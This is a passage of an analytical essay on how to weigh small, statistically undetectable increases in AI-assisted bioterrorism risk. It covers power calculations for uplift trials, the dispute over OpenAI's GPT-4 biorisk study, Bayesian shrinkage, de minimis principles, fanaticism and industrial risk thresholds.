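To test for significance, researchers assume that AI has no effect and calculate how often chance alone would favour AI at least as much as the actual result did. This frequency is the p-value, and by convention they call a result significant if it is below 5%. In the laboratory trial it was 76%, because the AI group did slightly worse. A high p-value means that the data are consistent with no effect, but they may be just as consistent with a large one. A confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that the same kind of test would not reject, helps to show whether they are. The trial's interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62,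 so AI could have halved the success rate, doubled it or had no effect.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but far fewer people succeeded than they expected. They calculate that, at the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17%. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times as many, for a significant result.

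The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 and p2 are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit, and 0.84 to 80% power. Because the gap between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people. The table starts from a success rate of 6.6%. Its last column compares two explanations of the trial's nine successes, four with AI and five without, and shows how many times more likely that split is if AI has no effect than if it has the effect in the first column.

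| True effect of AI on success | People needed per group | Support for "no effect" from the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Triples it | about 100 | 6.5 times |
| Doubles it | about 320 | 2.5 times |
| Raises it 1.4-fold | about 1,640 | 1.4 times |
| Raises it by 5% | about 91,000 | 1.03 times |

(These are approximations. An exact test for small counts needs 10–15% more people in the first two rows, and a one-sided test like the trial's, which looks only for a benefit from AI, needs about a fifth fewer throughout.)

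With about 77 people per group, the trial provides fairly good evidence against a tripling but almost none about a 5% rise. Detecting a 5% rise would take about 182,000 volunteers, more than the number of people who earn degrees in biological or biomedical sciences in the United States each year. One laboratory running the same eight-week trial six times a year would need about two centuries to test that many people.

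Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by measuring something that more people achieve. About 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so detecting a 5% relative rise would take about 5,000 people per group. But the study would then measure only help with growing cells, which may add little to the chance of a completed attack.

The trial does rule out some large effects. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the ten-point gain in Righetti's imagined trial. This holds only for similar volunteers using mid-2025 models, because a confidence interval accounts for chance but not for later improvements in the models.

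### Waiting for real attacks

When trials can't detect a small effect, a year without an epidemic in the record of attacks provides little evidence about it either. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic is either 0.15% or 1.05%, Righetti's estimates without and with AI help. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.85% under the lower estimate and 98.95% under the higher one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by 0.9985/0.9895, or about 1.009.

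| Years without an epidemic | Odds in favour of 0.15%, starting from even |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 331 | 20 to 1 |

So if no attack came, even a sevenfold rise in the risk would go undetected for centuries. At 1.05% a year, there is a 90% chance of no attack in the first ten years, so a government that found those ten years reassuring would usually be reassured whether or not AI had raised the risk. One epidemic would be much stronger evidence, because it would shift the odds sevenfold towards the higher estimate, but by then around 2.5 million people would have died.

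### The dispute over OpenAI's study

Researchers' choice of test can also determine whether a result counts as noise. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the company's GPT-4 study. Fifty experts and 50 students did five written tasks, half of each group with the model, and graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift and said none of the results was statistically significant.

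A footnote added that the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. Instead, the company ran 50 tests, one for each combination of task, group and measure, with five measures that included accuracy and time taken. If the model had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one came out significant by luck. The company therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so a result needed a p-value below 0.1% to count as significant.

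Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that this correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one worked. OpenAI had one obvious question: whether people do better with the model. Marcus argued that a single test of that question needs no correction, and that by correcting anyway, probably through inexperience, OpenAI had understated the risk. Walsh (2024) also writes that the public criticism centered on the correction.

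Marcus is right about the main point. The corrected tests are suited to finding out which tasks GPT-4 helps with, but a decision about releasing it depends first on whether it helps at all. The correction also makes real effects much harder to detect. If the model raised scores on a task by half the usual spread between people, an uncorrected test with 25 people in each group would detect this a little over half the time. With a significance threshold of 0.1%, the test would detect it less than a tenth of the time. However, OpenAI did not publicly commit to total accuracy as its main measure before the study, so choosing it after seeing the results would be a mild form of the problem that the correction is meant to prevent.

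Some of his other arguments are weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. He also points out that four of 25 experts with the model reached that score on one task, against one of 25 without it, and calls them four times more likely to succeed. A gap that large in favour of the model would arise by chance about 17% of the time. He also picked this result from ten comparisons, so it needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

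Hong and colleagues faced the same choice and did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each a distinct laboratory skill. Without a correction, the p-value of 2.5% for growing cells among regular attenders is significant. It would not be if they had divided the 5% threshold by the four tasks they tested.

In most research, false positives are the main worry because they put mistaken findings into the literature. OpenAI acknowledged that tests for dangerous capabilities are different, since a false negative may do far more harm than a false alarm. People can easily lose this distinction when they describe the result. One person titled an online post about the study *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, but wrote in the text that the study could not detect small effects.

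People who accept that the 0.88 points were a real effect could still disagree about whether it mattered. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, repeats the warning that a significant effect need not be an important one. OpenAI said it was uncertain how meaningful the increases were, and nobody has shown how a point on its scale translates into a chance of a successful attack.

### Acting on the best estimate

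Health economists have argued for decades that decisions should not depend on statistical significance. In the classic source, *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) proposed that a health service, which has to give patients one treatment or another, should choose the one with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. Gabrio explains in *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* that the service must choose now, that a wrong choice is equally bad in either direction, and that it makes no difference which treatment is current practice. A significance test favours current practice, because the new treatment is adopted only if its advantage is clear.

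Dakin and Wordsworth's *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited* gives an example from a Scottish trial of fertility treatments. One treatment led to six more births per 100 women than doing nothing, with a p-value of 0.09. Analysts who treat a non-significant difference as zero would recommend doing nothing, because it is cheaper. But the treatment cost £5,604 per additional birth, and surveys put the value of a birth at £10,000 or more, so on the best estimate it was worth providing. The uncertainty mattered instead for deciding whether to pay for more research. Dakin and Wordsworth calculate that removing all the uncertainty would have been worth up to £11.4 million.

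Andrew Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, shows how much the two approaches can differ. A company considers an innovation that costs $10,000. Before any test, its forecast of the benefit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100,000. The company then runs an experiment to estimate the benefit. The estimate's standard error is the typical size of its error due to chance. The table shows how large the estimate must be before the company should adopt the innovation. The first row extends his example.

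| Standard error | Estimate needed to expect a gain | Estimate needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,001 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,100 | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

In the last row, an estimate of $50,000 is far from significant, but the company should still adopt the innovation. In the first row, an estimate of $5,000 is highly significant, but the company should decline because the benefit is real but smaller than the cost. Only the middle column accounts for the innovation's cost.

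For an AI system, the innovation might be a safeguard and the benefit the deaths it prevents. On this reasoning, a developer cannot reject the safeguard merely because the harm it addresses isn't statistically significant. But acting on the best estimate can't mean acting on whatever number a study produced. The laboratory trial estimated a ratio of 0.79 for its main result. Taken literally, this implies that giving novices AI models reduces the risk of an attack by about a fifth, and that developers should hand the models out as a safety measure. Nobody believes this, because everyone has other information about what the models can do.

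### Pulling noisy estimates towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky made this point about charities in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally* (2011), for which Amodei wrote up the mathematics. Some donors estimated how much good a donation would do by multiplying rough guesses, then gave wherever the estimate was highest. Karnofsky argued that a rough estimate should count for less than a solid one, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

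He borrows an example from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70 and ranks higher. In general, if both the prior belief and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

(prior mean / σ0² + estimate / s²) / (1/σ0² + 1/s²)

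where σ0 is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the standard error of the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior.

The adjustment is especially important when people pick out the most striking of several estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth zero, each estimated with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. The same bias arises when someone quotes the most alarming of many tests of an AI model. With ten tests of a model that has no effect, the highest result will average about 1.5 standard errors above zero. This kind of selection probably accounts for part of Marcus's fourfold figure.

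The laboratory trial shows how the adjustment works. On a logarithmic scale, which is best for ratios, the trial's interval implies a standard error of about 0.61. The table shows what three people with different beliefs before the trial should conclude from the real result, and from an imagined trial of the same precision in which AI tripled the success rate.

| Belief before the trial (95% range) | After the real result of 0.79 | After an imagined result of 3 |
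|---|---|---|
| AI multiplies success by 2.25 (0.8–6) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| AI has no effect, but this is uncertain (0.4–2.7) | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| AI has no effect, and this is fairly certain (0.7–1.5) | 0.98 | 1.1 |

The 2.25 in the first row is the ratio implied by the rise forecasters expected, from 12% to 27%, and the range around it is an assumption. The last figure in the second row is calculated from the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.10. The estimate has a weight of 1/0.61², or 2.7, and the prior has a weight of 1/0.5², or 4, so the adjusted logarithm is 2.7 × 1.10 / (2.7 + 4), or about 0.44. This corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6.

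Adjusting a noisy effect makes it smaller but seldom reduces it to zero. Reporting the imagined tripling at face value would exaggerate the effect, but even the firm sceptic in the last row should still expect a rise of about 11%. That is more than twice the 5% rise that adds 188 expected deaths a year on Righetti's baseline.

Combining results across tasks can also make an estimated effect larger. Hong and colleagues' statistical model of all five tasks pulls the result for each task towards the average of the others. Since AI users did better on most tasks, this raised the estimate for the core sequence from 0.79 to 1.32.

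The method's weakness is that the prior may determine the answer, as the table shows. Karnofsky concedes that the right comparison group is debatable and that he often relies on intuition, which can become an excuse for believing what one wants. For AI models, there is at least other evidence. People usually do better on written tests with a model, which makes a prior centred on some benefit more reasonable than one centred on no benefit. However, success on paper carries over only partly to the laboratory.

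The shape of the prior matters too. Karnofsky considers an estimate whose error is as large as the estimate itself. With a bell-shaped prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a claimed value of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1), so extravagant claims count for less, with a claim of 10 becoming about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the bell curve is wrong for some such cases. Deaths from epidemics are an example, because they are heavy-tailed and extreme cases such as the 1918 influenza have happened. This formula is a reasonable way to shrink a noisy estimate of how much AI helps, but applying it to the death toll would rule out the worst epidemics by assumption.

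### Putting the burden on showing that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test assumes no effect and requires evidence of harm. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead chooses a margin, the largest acceptable effect, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large. The data show that the effect is small only if they reject this assumption, which in practice means that the confidence interval must lie entirely inside the margin. For a dangerous capability, only the upper side of the margin matters, and researchers call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

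The laboratory trial would pass such a test if the margin were a threefold rise, since the upper end of its interval is 2.62. It would narrowly fail if the margin were a doubling, because even the less demanding one-sided limit is about 2.2. So the data don't show that AI helps novices, but they also don't rule out that it doubles their success.

Analysts have often skipped this second test. Dakin and Wordsworth looked at studies from 2008 that compared treatments on cost alone, as if they worked equally well. Five were trials, and none reported whether it was large enough to show that the treatments were equivalent.

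The outcome of an equivalence test depends largely on the margin chosen. If AI has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed, a trial needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, about 700 to rule out a 1.5-fold rise, and about 70,000 to rule out a 5% rise. A regulator who required proof that a model raises success by less than 5% would therefore be banning it, whatever its real effect, and one who required proof of a rise of at least 5% would be approving it. Because the burden of proof decides the outcome for effects this small before anyone runs a trial, the regulator has to justify the choice of burden by comparing how bad each mistake would be.

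### When noise is a reason to disregard an effect

Noise is a good reason to set an effect aside if nobody can tell the effect's direction. The person in the second row of the earlier table, who expected no effect but was unsure, should conclude from the real trial that there is about a 40% chance that AI helps novices and a 60% chance that it hinders them. The average effect is then close to zero, and that person has no reason from the trial to restrict the model or to promote it. But this argument holds only if the direction is unknown. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helps with a typical task at 85.5%, and their participants used models that are now more than a year old.

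Waiting can also be reasonable if a cheap test could settle the question. Claxton assumes that the decision can't be deferred, but a developer can often delay a release or limit it to a few users, and should be more willing to do so if it couldn't reverse the release later. Dakin and Wordsworth describe a trial of steroid sprays for children with glue ear. The chance that the drug improved cure rates was at most 65%, and the conclusion depended on the measure used. They suggest that in such a case a health service might provide the treatment only as part of further research.

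However, the test must be able to change the decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model causes $5 billion of expected harm a year and a 70% chance that it causes none, and that a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would prevent the harm. The expected harm is $1.5 billion a year, so the safeguard is worth having. A perfect test would save $700 million a year on average, because in 70% of cases the safeguard would be unnecessary and could be skipped.

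Suppose the only available test is another trial the size of Active Site's, and that the harmful model would raise novices' success 1.4-fold. The trial would fail to detect this effect about nine times in ten. After a non-significant result, the chance that the model is harmful would fall only from 30% to about 28%, and the expected harm to about $1.4 billion. The developer should use the safeguard whatever the result, so waiting for the trial before introducing it would only add risk.

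The same holds for any effect too small for a feasible study to detect. We should expect a non-significant result whether or not the effect exists, so that result is no reason to treat the effect as zero. People who claim a 5% rise have to defend the figure on other grounds, such as how much the model helps with each step of an attack and how many people would attempt one. If those grounds are poor, that is a good objection to the figure, and a better one than the lack of a significant result.

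## Deciding whether very small probabilities should count

Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system raises the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic by about one in 13,000. They could still disagree about how people should choose, because some might say that so small a chance doesn't matter, however many people the epidemic would kill.

### Parfit's reactors and voters

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) lists ignoring very small chances as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". He allows that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But he agrees with most people that a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million people.

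Suppose engineers ignored every chance of one in a million or less, and each component of a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that caused a catastrophe. Parfit, whose example this is, says only that a reactor has many such components. If it had 1,000, and they failed independently, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.1% a day and 31% a year. By ignoring the risk from each component, the engineers would ignore a total risk that none of them would accept.

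The example persuades partly because the catastrophe soon becomes likely. An extra one in 13,000 a year adds up to less than 1% over a century. Parfit's example of voting is closer to this case. He uses an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested state has one chance in a hundred million of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote is twice what the average American would gain if the better candidate won. Voting is therefore worthwhile if that average gain is more than half the burden of voting. The voter will almost certainly never decide an election, but may still have good reason to vote because so many people would benefit.

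In Parfit's view, a small chance matters if it affects a great many people or if people take it a great many times. An engineered epidemic could kill millions, so he would count even a small chance of one, whether or not repetition made it likely.

### Pascal's mugging and the defence of ignoring

The best-known reason for doubt comes from Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*. In this imagined dialogue, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to reward him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* reproduces the offer, in which the mugger values the money at one happy day and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 days against a loss of one, so Pascal must hand over the wallet if he maximises expected value. Baumann (2009) points out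 that the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has named the probability, and can therefore always make the reward large enough.

One response is to treat a chance that small as zero. Bradley Monton calls this "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 to solve a puzzle about gambling. Nicholas Smith defended a version of the idea in 2014, and Monton defended it in 2019. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) sets out both arguments and answers them.

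Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, so Smith concludes that we may also ignore one whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this permission needs its own margin of error, which doubles the probability we may ignore, and that repeating the step would eventually let us ignore everything. He adds that Smith seems to prefer a version that sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely outcome when a choice has finitely many possible outcomes. A developer who lists "epidemic" as one of a few possible outcomes of a release could not use that version to ignore an epidemic.

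Monton argues that maximising expected value works well in the long run, when gains and losses average out, but that people live only once and nobody faces a one-in-a-trillion gamble often enough for this to happen. Wilkinson finds this reasonable when people gamble with their own lives, but less so when the consequences fall on the world, where countless people make such choices. Zhao also appeals to the long run in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that when people think of a decision as part of a long series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time.

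Monton can partly answer this, since no company or government lasts 13,000 years, and even a developer whose model answers billions of questions might never see its losses average out. But other activities also carry small risks, and a society that accepts a thousand unrelated risks, each with a one in 13,000 chance of disaster a year, should expect a disaster about every 13 years.

Pascal's mugging is also a weaker reason to ignore the risk of an epidemic than it seems. The mugger can always promise more, but an epidemic can't kill more than the roughly eight billion people alive. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of killing all of them has an expected toll of less than a millionth of one death, so people who count only those deaths can ignore it without a special rule. The problem returns for people who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, because the number of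 people who could live in the future has no obvious limit. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a new mugging from such claims about the long-term future.

### Drawing a line

Risk managers call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith) traces the term to a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A principle of ignoring such risks is useful to regulators, who can't study everything. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) attack the principle most directly in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, where they discuss several ways of deciding which risks are small enough.

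Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against a rule that regulators should ignore any risk whose effects nobody could detect afterwards. Such a rule would formalise the complaint that a small rise is "only noise". In their example, taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, from zero to 0.5%, from 1% to 1.5% and from 10% to 10.5%. If 1,000 people are exposed to each substance, each kills five of them on average. Doctors can identify the victims in the group that had no previous risk. In the group that started at 10%, the five extra deaths are hard to detect because there are about 100 others, a number that typically varies by nine or ten through chance alone. A regulator following the rule would therefore ignore the third substance only because the people it killed were already in danger from something else, even though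 it kills as many people as the first.

Another proposal is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. Under this rule, the 100,000 expected deaths a year that Greenblatt estimates from open models would be negligible, because natural epidemics have killed far more people on average. But a high natural death toll is no reason to disregard additional deaths.

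Most regulators who want a cut-off would choose a number. Some writers have suggested one in 10,000, and others one in a million. The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks the limit is vague but says nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that no number suits every population. If each person faces a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death from some chemical, a town of 1,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing anyone, and its council might reasonably ignore the risk, but if every town in the world does the same, about 8,000 people will die.

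Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a probability cut-off makes sense only for a whole population over time. Regulators would then have to predict every other risk that people will face, so the cut-off would no longer save them any work. That requirement may be too strict, since regulators can roughly estimate the total probability. But once they have that estimate, they can multiply it by the harm and compare the result with the cost of prevention, so they have little need for the cut-off.

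*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports that Aven and Seif regard the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. That is plausible if tiny risks cost much more to remove than larger ones, because ignoring them would then usually lead to the same choices as weighing every cost and benefit. A regulator could also apply the cut-off to expected harm instead of probability, as the risk analyst Joseph Fiksel proposed. Such a rule would ignore a one-in-a-million chance of one death but might not ignore the same chance of a million deaths.

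Ignoring a risk completely has odder results. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. A committee that ignores the risk must call the paints equally good. It could use ignored risks to break ties, but if the safer paint cost a penny more, the paints would no longer be tied and the committee would have to buy the riskier one.

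### How the outcomes are divided

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that whether a probability falls below a cut-off also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year for an epidemic is far above one in a million. But suppose an analyst splits that risk into 12,000 entries, one for an epidemic starting in each of 1,000 cities in each month of the year. If all are equally likely, each has a probability of about one in eight million. If the analyst ignored everything below one in a million, they would ignore every entry and conclude that there was no risk of an epidemic.

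Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, which they call "tail discounting". It groups outcomes by how good or bad they are. To assess a bad outcome, the analyst finds the chance of any outcome at least that bad. If that chance is below the cut-off, the analyst uses the outcome only to break ties. Dividing epidemics by city and month would then make no difference, because the analyst would add together the chances of all epidemics that killed at least as many people as the one being assessed.

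Tail discounting still gives strange answers close to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and one risk would kill everyone with a probability just below it, while another would kill one person with a probability just above it. The rule treats the risk to one person as more serious, even if the probabilities differ by only a trillionth of a percent. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of Nicolausian discounting, including this one, leads either to judgements as extreme as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

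### The price of every alternative

Philosophers call the opposite view fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite good so valuable that that chance of it is better than getting the smaller good for certain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, extends the claim to harm, so that for every bad outcome, some disaster is extreme enough that a tiny chance of it is worse.

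Beckstead and Thomas use an example to show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one for 100 years with 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Each of the three possible responses has a drawback.

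| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept every exchange | A near-certain death in return for a practically worthless ticket |
| Refuse at some point | A refusal to risk slightly more for any increase in the reward, however large |
| Deny that the last ticket is better than the first, though each was better than the one before | "Better than" no longer gives a consistent ranking |

People who refuse at some point usually do so either by ignoring small chances or by saying that the value of happy years has an upper limit. But if value has a limit, the value of helping people today depends on how much good has already happened elsewhere. Wilkinson gives the example of ancient Egypt. Someone might have to study its history before deciding whether to take a risk now, although nothing done today can affect the Egyptians. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with distant galaxies. They find an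 upper limit on harm especially implausible, since an additional bad life doesn't seem less bad just because there are many others.

Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with simple principles about when one gamble is better than another. Under weak assumptions, it also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit is better than any certain finite benefit. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics would in practice devote all their effort to tiny chances of infinite value. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* offers a middle position that allows people to leave some of these gambles unranked.

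Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is still the most plausible option, and he distrusts the intuition that it must be wrong. In experiments, people have refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and many saw no difference between an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm and one with no risk. Jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. These findings are a good reason to distrust intuitions about probabilities near 1%, where the larger estimates for AI-assisted attack lie. They support fanaticism less strongly, because people who correct those errors can still object to the devil's last ticket.

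Most of this dispute doesn't need to be settled to assess biological attacks. The devil's exchanges lead to absurdity because the prize can grow without limit, whereas the number of people now alive is limited to about eight billion. If only their deaths count, a chance of killing everyone must be above one in eight million to have a higher expected toll than 1,000 certain deaths. Someone can therefore count small chances of an epidemic without accepting fanaticism, as long as the argument doesn't depend on unlimited numbers of future people.

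### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Heavy tails can cause trouble even without a mugger. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that scientists know too little about extreme warming to give it a rapidly vanishing probability, and that the expected loss from climate change might therefore have no finite value. He called this result the dismal theorem. A simplified version supposes that the chance of a loss greater than x is (x0/x)^α, where x0 is the smallest loss considered and α measures how quickly larger losses become rarer. The average loss is then

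E[X] = x0 + ∫ (x0/x)^α dx, with x running from x0 to infinity

which is infinite if α is 1 or less. When α is exactly 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely. Each doubling of the loss then adds the same amount to the average, and the doublings never end.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and welfare must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second condition implausible, since a society that accepted it would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. The theorem also assumes that people can't learn of the danger and act in time. Weitzman agreed that limiting the loss makes the average loss finite, but answered that the average then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

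Deaths from an epidemic have a limit, so expected deaths can't be infinite, but Weitzman's answer still applies. The table assumes that an epidemic kills at least 10,000 people and that α is 0.5, which makes a toll 100 times as large one-tenth as likely. This α was chosen to show the effect of the limit. The last column multiplies each average by the extra annual probability of one in 13,000.

| Largest possible toll | Average deaths per epidemic | Extra expected deaths a year |
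|---|---|---|
| 10 million | about 620,000 | about 47 |
| 100 million | about 2 million | about 150 |
| Everyone (8 billion) | about 18 million | about 1,340 |

Half of the last average comes from a chance of about one in 900 that an epidemic, once started, kills everyone. An analyst should therefore report the averages under several limits, so readers can see whether a decision depends on the worst case.

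### Where the estimates for AI fall

Righetti's yearly estimates, 0.15% without AI help and 1.05% with it, are about 15 and 105 times the highest cut-off mentioned above, one in 10,000. Both would therefore count if the cut-off applies to the chance that an epidemic happens anywhere in the world. But risk managers often apply cut-offs to one person's lifetime chance of dying. In a population of eight billion with 80-year lives, a lifetime cut-off of one in 10,000 would exclude anything that killed fewer than 10,000 people a year on average. The whole baseline of 3,750 expected deaths a year would be negligible.

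The effect of a single AI system is smaller still, and whether it falls below a cut-off depends on the unit used. The table divides the 5% rise in several ways, assuming where relevant that ten releases or a billion answers a year contribute equal shares.

| Unit | Chance | Below one in 10,000? | Below one in a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise, over ten years | 1 in 1,300 | No | No |
| The rise, over one year | 1 in 13,000 | Yes | No |
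| One release's share, over one year | 1 in 130,000 | Yes | No |
| One person's lifetime risk of death from the rise | 1 in 530,000 | Yes | No |
| One answer's share | 1 in 13 trillion | Yes | Yes |

Every row describes the same 188 expected deaths a year or a share of them. Without disputing any estimate, a developer who wanted to ignore the risk could consider one answer at a time, and a critic who wanted to include it could add up ten years. The principle doesn't specify a unit, so people who rely on it have to defend their choice of unit on other grounds. In practice a developer chooses policies, not single answers, so a cut-off that excluded single answers would be like the engineers' rule for single components.

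A developer also can't easily show that the risk from a release is below one in a trillion, the level Peterson thinks nobody disputes is small enough to ignore. The chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far larger than the calculated risk, as with Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years.

Anyone who counts a one-in-13-trillion chance that an answer contributes to an epidemic must also count a similar chance that another answer helps a researcher prevent one.

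## Setting a limit on risk itself

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works routinely deal with tiny probabilities of disaster by setting a limit on how much risk is acceptable. This limit is called a risk threshold, and it can be stated either as the probability of a given size of harm or as expected harm. Several researchers want AI developers to have one too.

### Limits in other industries

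The best-known limit comes from American aviation. A failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). If the world's airliners flew 100 million hours a year, a fault at this limit would occur about once every ten years. The limit looks so strict partly because an hour is a small unit. If a language model gave a billion answers a year, a limit of one in a billion per answer would allow about one catastrophe a year.

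The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals set limits relative to the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should not raise a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident by more than 0.1%, and the plant's operation should not raise their risk of dying of cancer by more than 0.1%. British nuclear regulators use fixed limits, and consider the risk unacceptable if a plant gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying in a year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. Between these limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

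These limits protect individuals, so they treat one accident that kills 1,000 people like 1,000 accidents that each kill one. Many regulators therefore add a limit for large accidents, which often takes the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

where F(N) is the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people, C sets the overall strictness, and a sets how much rarer the larger accidents must be.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at an industrial site is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. We can extend this single point to larger accidents. If a is 1, C is 50/5,000, or 0.01, and the limit for an accident that kills 10,000 people is one in a million a year. If a is 2, that limit falls to one in 200 million. The Dutch nuclear industry uses an a of 2 and starts from a stricter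 point, one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths, so its limit for 10,000 deaths is one in 100 billion.

When a is 1, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths is the same all along the curve. Someone who cares only about expected deaths has no reason to set a to 2, which counts a death as worse if many others die with it. A regulator might still do so because a huge disaster damages a society in ways the death toll doesn't measure, or because estimates for the rarest accidents are the least reliable.

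Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Those limits vary widely for large accidents. In one survey they cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

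### One risk, four verdicts

Righetti's baseline for lone attackers is a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, or 3,750 expected deaths a year. The table applies four of these limits to that baseline and to a 5% rise in it.

| Limit | What it allows | Baseline | A 5% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear goal, applied to the toll of natural epidemics | 2,360 deaths a year | 1.6 times the limit | Below it |
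| One in a million a year for each person | 8,000 deaths a year worldwide | Below it | Below it |
| British accident limit, extended with a = 1 | One epidemic in a million years | 1,500 times the limit | 75 times the limit |
| Dutch nuclear limit | One epidemic in 100 billion years | 150 million times the limit | 7.5 million times the limit |

If the baseline risk is spread over eight billion people, each person has less than a one in two million chance of dying from it in a given year, which British nuclear regulators would call broadly acceptable. But the same risk is 1,500 times too high when it is measured as a single event.

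None of these limits was designed for this use. The British accident limit applies to a single site, whose operator can reduce the risk by installing another valve or closing the plant. A country with 1,000 such sites, each exactly at the limit, would average one accident of that size every five years. Righetti's baseline covers every lone attacker in the world, a risk that no operator controls.

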